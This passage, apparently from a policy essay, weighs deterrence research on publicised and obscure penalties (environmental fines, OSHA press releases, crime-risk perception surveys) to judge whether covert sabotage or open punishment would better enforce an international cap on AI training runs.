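The effect of a fine also faded quickly. If ten other states each had a 5 per cent chance of starting a forbidden project in a given year, and responded to an open punishment as the mills did to a fine, the punishment would prevent about half a project in total over the next two years. An agreement meant to last for decades could not rely on one early punishment.

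### What companies hear about penalties

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked companies what they knew, rather than measuring behaviour as Johnson's study and Shimshack and Ward's did. The researchers chose eight severe penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in press releases in the second half of 2000. One followed a sulphuric acid leak in Kentucky that forced a thousand people to leave their homes. Several others involved prison sentences.

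For each case, Thornton and colleagues telephoned companies in the same state and industry and asked for the person responsible for environmental compliance. Officials at 233 sites, about 80 per cent of those approached, agreed to take part. The interviewers described the offence and asked whether the official recognised it.

Only 42 per cent of those asked had heard of the penalty, even though they worked in the industry and state where it should have attracted the most attention. Yet 89 per cent could identify some enforcement action against another company. If each case has an independent 42 per cent chance of reaching a given company, four cases are enough for 89 per cent of companies to have heard of at least one, so the two figures are compatible.

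An AI agreement might produce fewer than four cases in a decade. An enforcer that wanted other states to know about its first open punishment would therefore have to inform each government directly as well as issue a statement.

In the same survey, 63 per cent of companies said they had taken some action after learning of a penalty elsewhere, though they may want to appear responsible. In a survey by Oregon DEQ, the state environmental regulator, only 14 per cent of companies had made changes in the previous three years after hearing about its penalties against others, while 38 per cent had done so after hearing about its inspections. The questions were different, but the gap between 14 and 63 per cent shows that neither figure is very reliable.

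Most of the companies that Thornton and colleagues studied were already trying to comply, for reasons other than fear of penalties. News of penalties reminded these companies to check that their procedures were working, and reassured them that competitors could not get away with cheating. Thornton and colleagues therefore did not conclude that such news mainly frightens companies. They quote the wartime American price controller Chester Bowles, who thought that 20 per cent of people would obey any regulation, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would go along with it as long as the 5 per cent were caught and punished.

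The members of an AI agreement that keep to the cap resemble Bowles's 75 per cent, who comply as long as they believe cheats will be caught and punished. Covert sabotage may stop a cheat, but it doesn't reassure these members. Failing to reassure them could matter more than failing to frighten a determined violator, because they outnumber the determined violators.

For a companion study, *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries. They found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than news of particular cases. The managers assumed, without keeping count, that serious violations led to penalties.

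This gives some support to the argument that a declared threat can deter without a recent example. Monthly datacentre inspections may do more to maintain belief in enforcement than an occasional dramatic punishment. But American managers hold that belief after decades of inspections and public prosecutions. A new agreement would have no such history, and would never build one if its enforcer worked only in secret.

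### Open punishments that nobody notices

Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, examined whether ordinary people, who unlike companies have no compliance staff, know how their area punishes crime. They interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties by telephone and compared their beliefs about the likelihood, severity and speed of punishment with official statistics for the same counties. Kleck, in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, later called the association between perceived and actual risks negligible.

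American courts sentence people openly, so secrecy cannot explain this. Most people simply never hear about most sentences. A county can therefore double the punishment it imposes, which Bentham called the "real" punishment, without changing the "apparent" punishment, which is what people believe it imposes.

Criminologists disagree about how much this damages deterrence theory. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* describes one group that sees it as a serious challenge and another that considers it misleading and uninformative. One could argue, for instance, that law-abiding people have no reason to learn the usual punishment for burglary. The argument would be stronger if offenders in the survey had differed from other respondents, but a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that criminals and non-criminals did not differ significantly in how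 they responded to perceived risk.

Kleck and Barnes (2013), in *Deterrence and Macro-Level Perceptions of Punishment Risks*, considered another possible defence: individual errors may cancel out, leaving the average belief in a county close to the truth. Even if they do, this offers little reassurance about an AI agreement. If one government overestimates the risk of punishment and another underestimates it, their average may be accurate, but the second government may still start a forbidden training run.

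Kleck and colleagues measured knowledge of general punishment levels, whereas OSHA's press releases drew attention to single cases. People can easily remember one vivid case without knowing how common such cases are. The few punishments under an AI agreement would be more like the vivid cases. Making a punishment public therefore has little value unless the enforcer also brings it to the attention of the states it wants to deter.

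### From companies to states

OSHA posts its inspection results online, where Johnson downloaded them, so any manager could have looked up even the penalties that OSHA did not publicise. Johnson was therefore comparing well-publicised penalties with obscure ones, not with secret ones. Covert sabotage hides the penalty on purpose. If obscurity alone removes much of a regulator's influence over other companies, secrecy should reduce an enforcer's influence at least as much.

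In all of these studies, a known regulator also imposed the penalties under a known rule. A saboteur can hide their identity and reasons as well as the damage. None of the studies tested how onlookers respond when they can see that something has gone wrong at another site but do not know who caused it or why. A government that hears of a failed training run is in that position, and the evidence on how it would respond still comes mainly from cases like Stuxnet and fast16.

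The stakes also differ greatly. One publicised OSHA case concerned a poultry plant in Georgia that lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. Such faults are cheap to correct, and a manager may correct them after reading one newspaper article. A government that expects superintelligence to decide its future has far more to gain from breaking an AI agreement. As in the onlooker model, publicity will not deter a government whose possible gain is large enough compared with its possible loss.

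Companies also break many rules through neglect, which a reminder can correct. A government is unlikely to build a datacentre and exceed a training cap by accident, so any improvement at other companies that came from reminders would probably not carry over to governments.

A 73 per cent fall in violations is an excellent result for a safety regulator, but an agreement against superintelligence might not survive the other 27 per cent, since one successful project could defeat its purpose. Johnson's estimate is also an average over hundreds of groups of workplaces. Perhaps ten states could attempt a forbidden run, and we can infer little from an average about what any one of them would do.

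Johnson found suggestive evidence that publicity also improved the behaviour of the publicised employers. This may not hold for violators of an AI agreement, because a state punished in public may retaliate, whereas employers cannot fine OSHA in return.

The lack of a common authority also limits what other states can infer from a punishment. A fine on one paper mill was informative to others because the same regulator oversaw them all, and Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills respond only to enforcement in their own jurisdiction. A state that enforces an agreement may punish an enemy for a breach it would excuse in an ally. A treaty body that investigated every suspected breach and published its findings would put members in a position more like that of the mills.

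Publicity matters less for large powers, whose intelligence services may detect an unannounced punishment. Smaller governments are more like the companies in the surveys. They have few staff to follow events abroad and could easily miss even a punishment that the enforcer had acknowledged.

Johnson's finding about unions may apply to states better than the size of his estimates does. Publicity changed employers' behaviour in strongly unionised areas, where workers had the power to punish them for a bad record. Trading partners, chip suppliers, voters and a state's own researchers could put similar pressure on a state, but secret sabotage gives them no information to act on. If so, publicity would have more effect on a government that imports its chips and answers to an electorate than on one that makes its own chips and controls its press. This fits Miller's finding that American sanctions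 deterred mainly states that depended on the United States.

The evidence applies most directly to enforcement within member states. Companies would probably carry out many of the training runs the agreement restricts, and each government would have to keep its own companies within the cap. An AI company that sees a domestic competitor lose its licence or pay a large fine is in a similar position to the employers and mills in these studies. The government could publish the breach and the penalty without revealing how it detected the run.

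Governments do not always publicise the punishments they impose. In an article on corporate crime, Diamantis complains that the US Department of Justice makes no effort to market its criminal enforcement against companies and keeps many of its resolutions secret. A government that treated breaches of an AI agreement this way would leave its other companies unsure whether the cap applied to them, and foreign governments unsure whether it enforced the cap at all.
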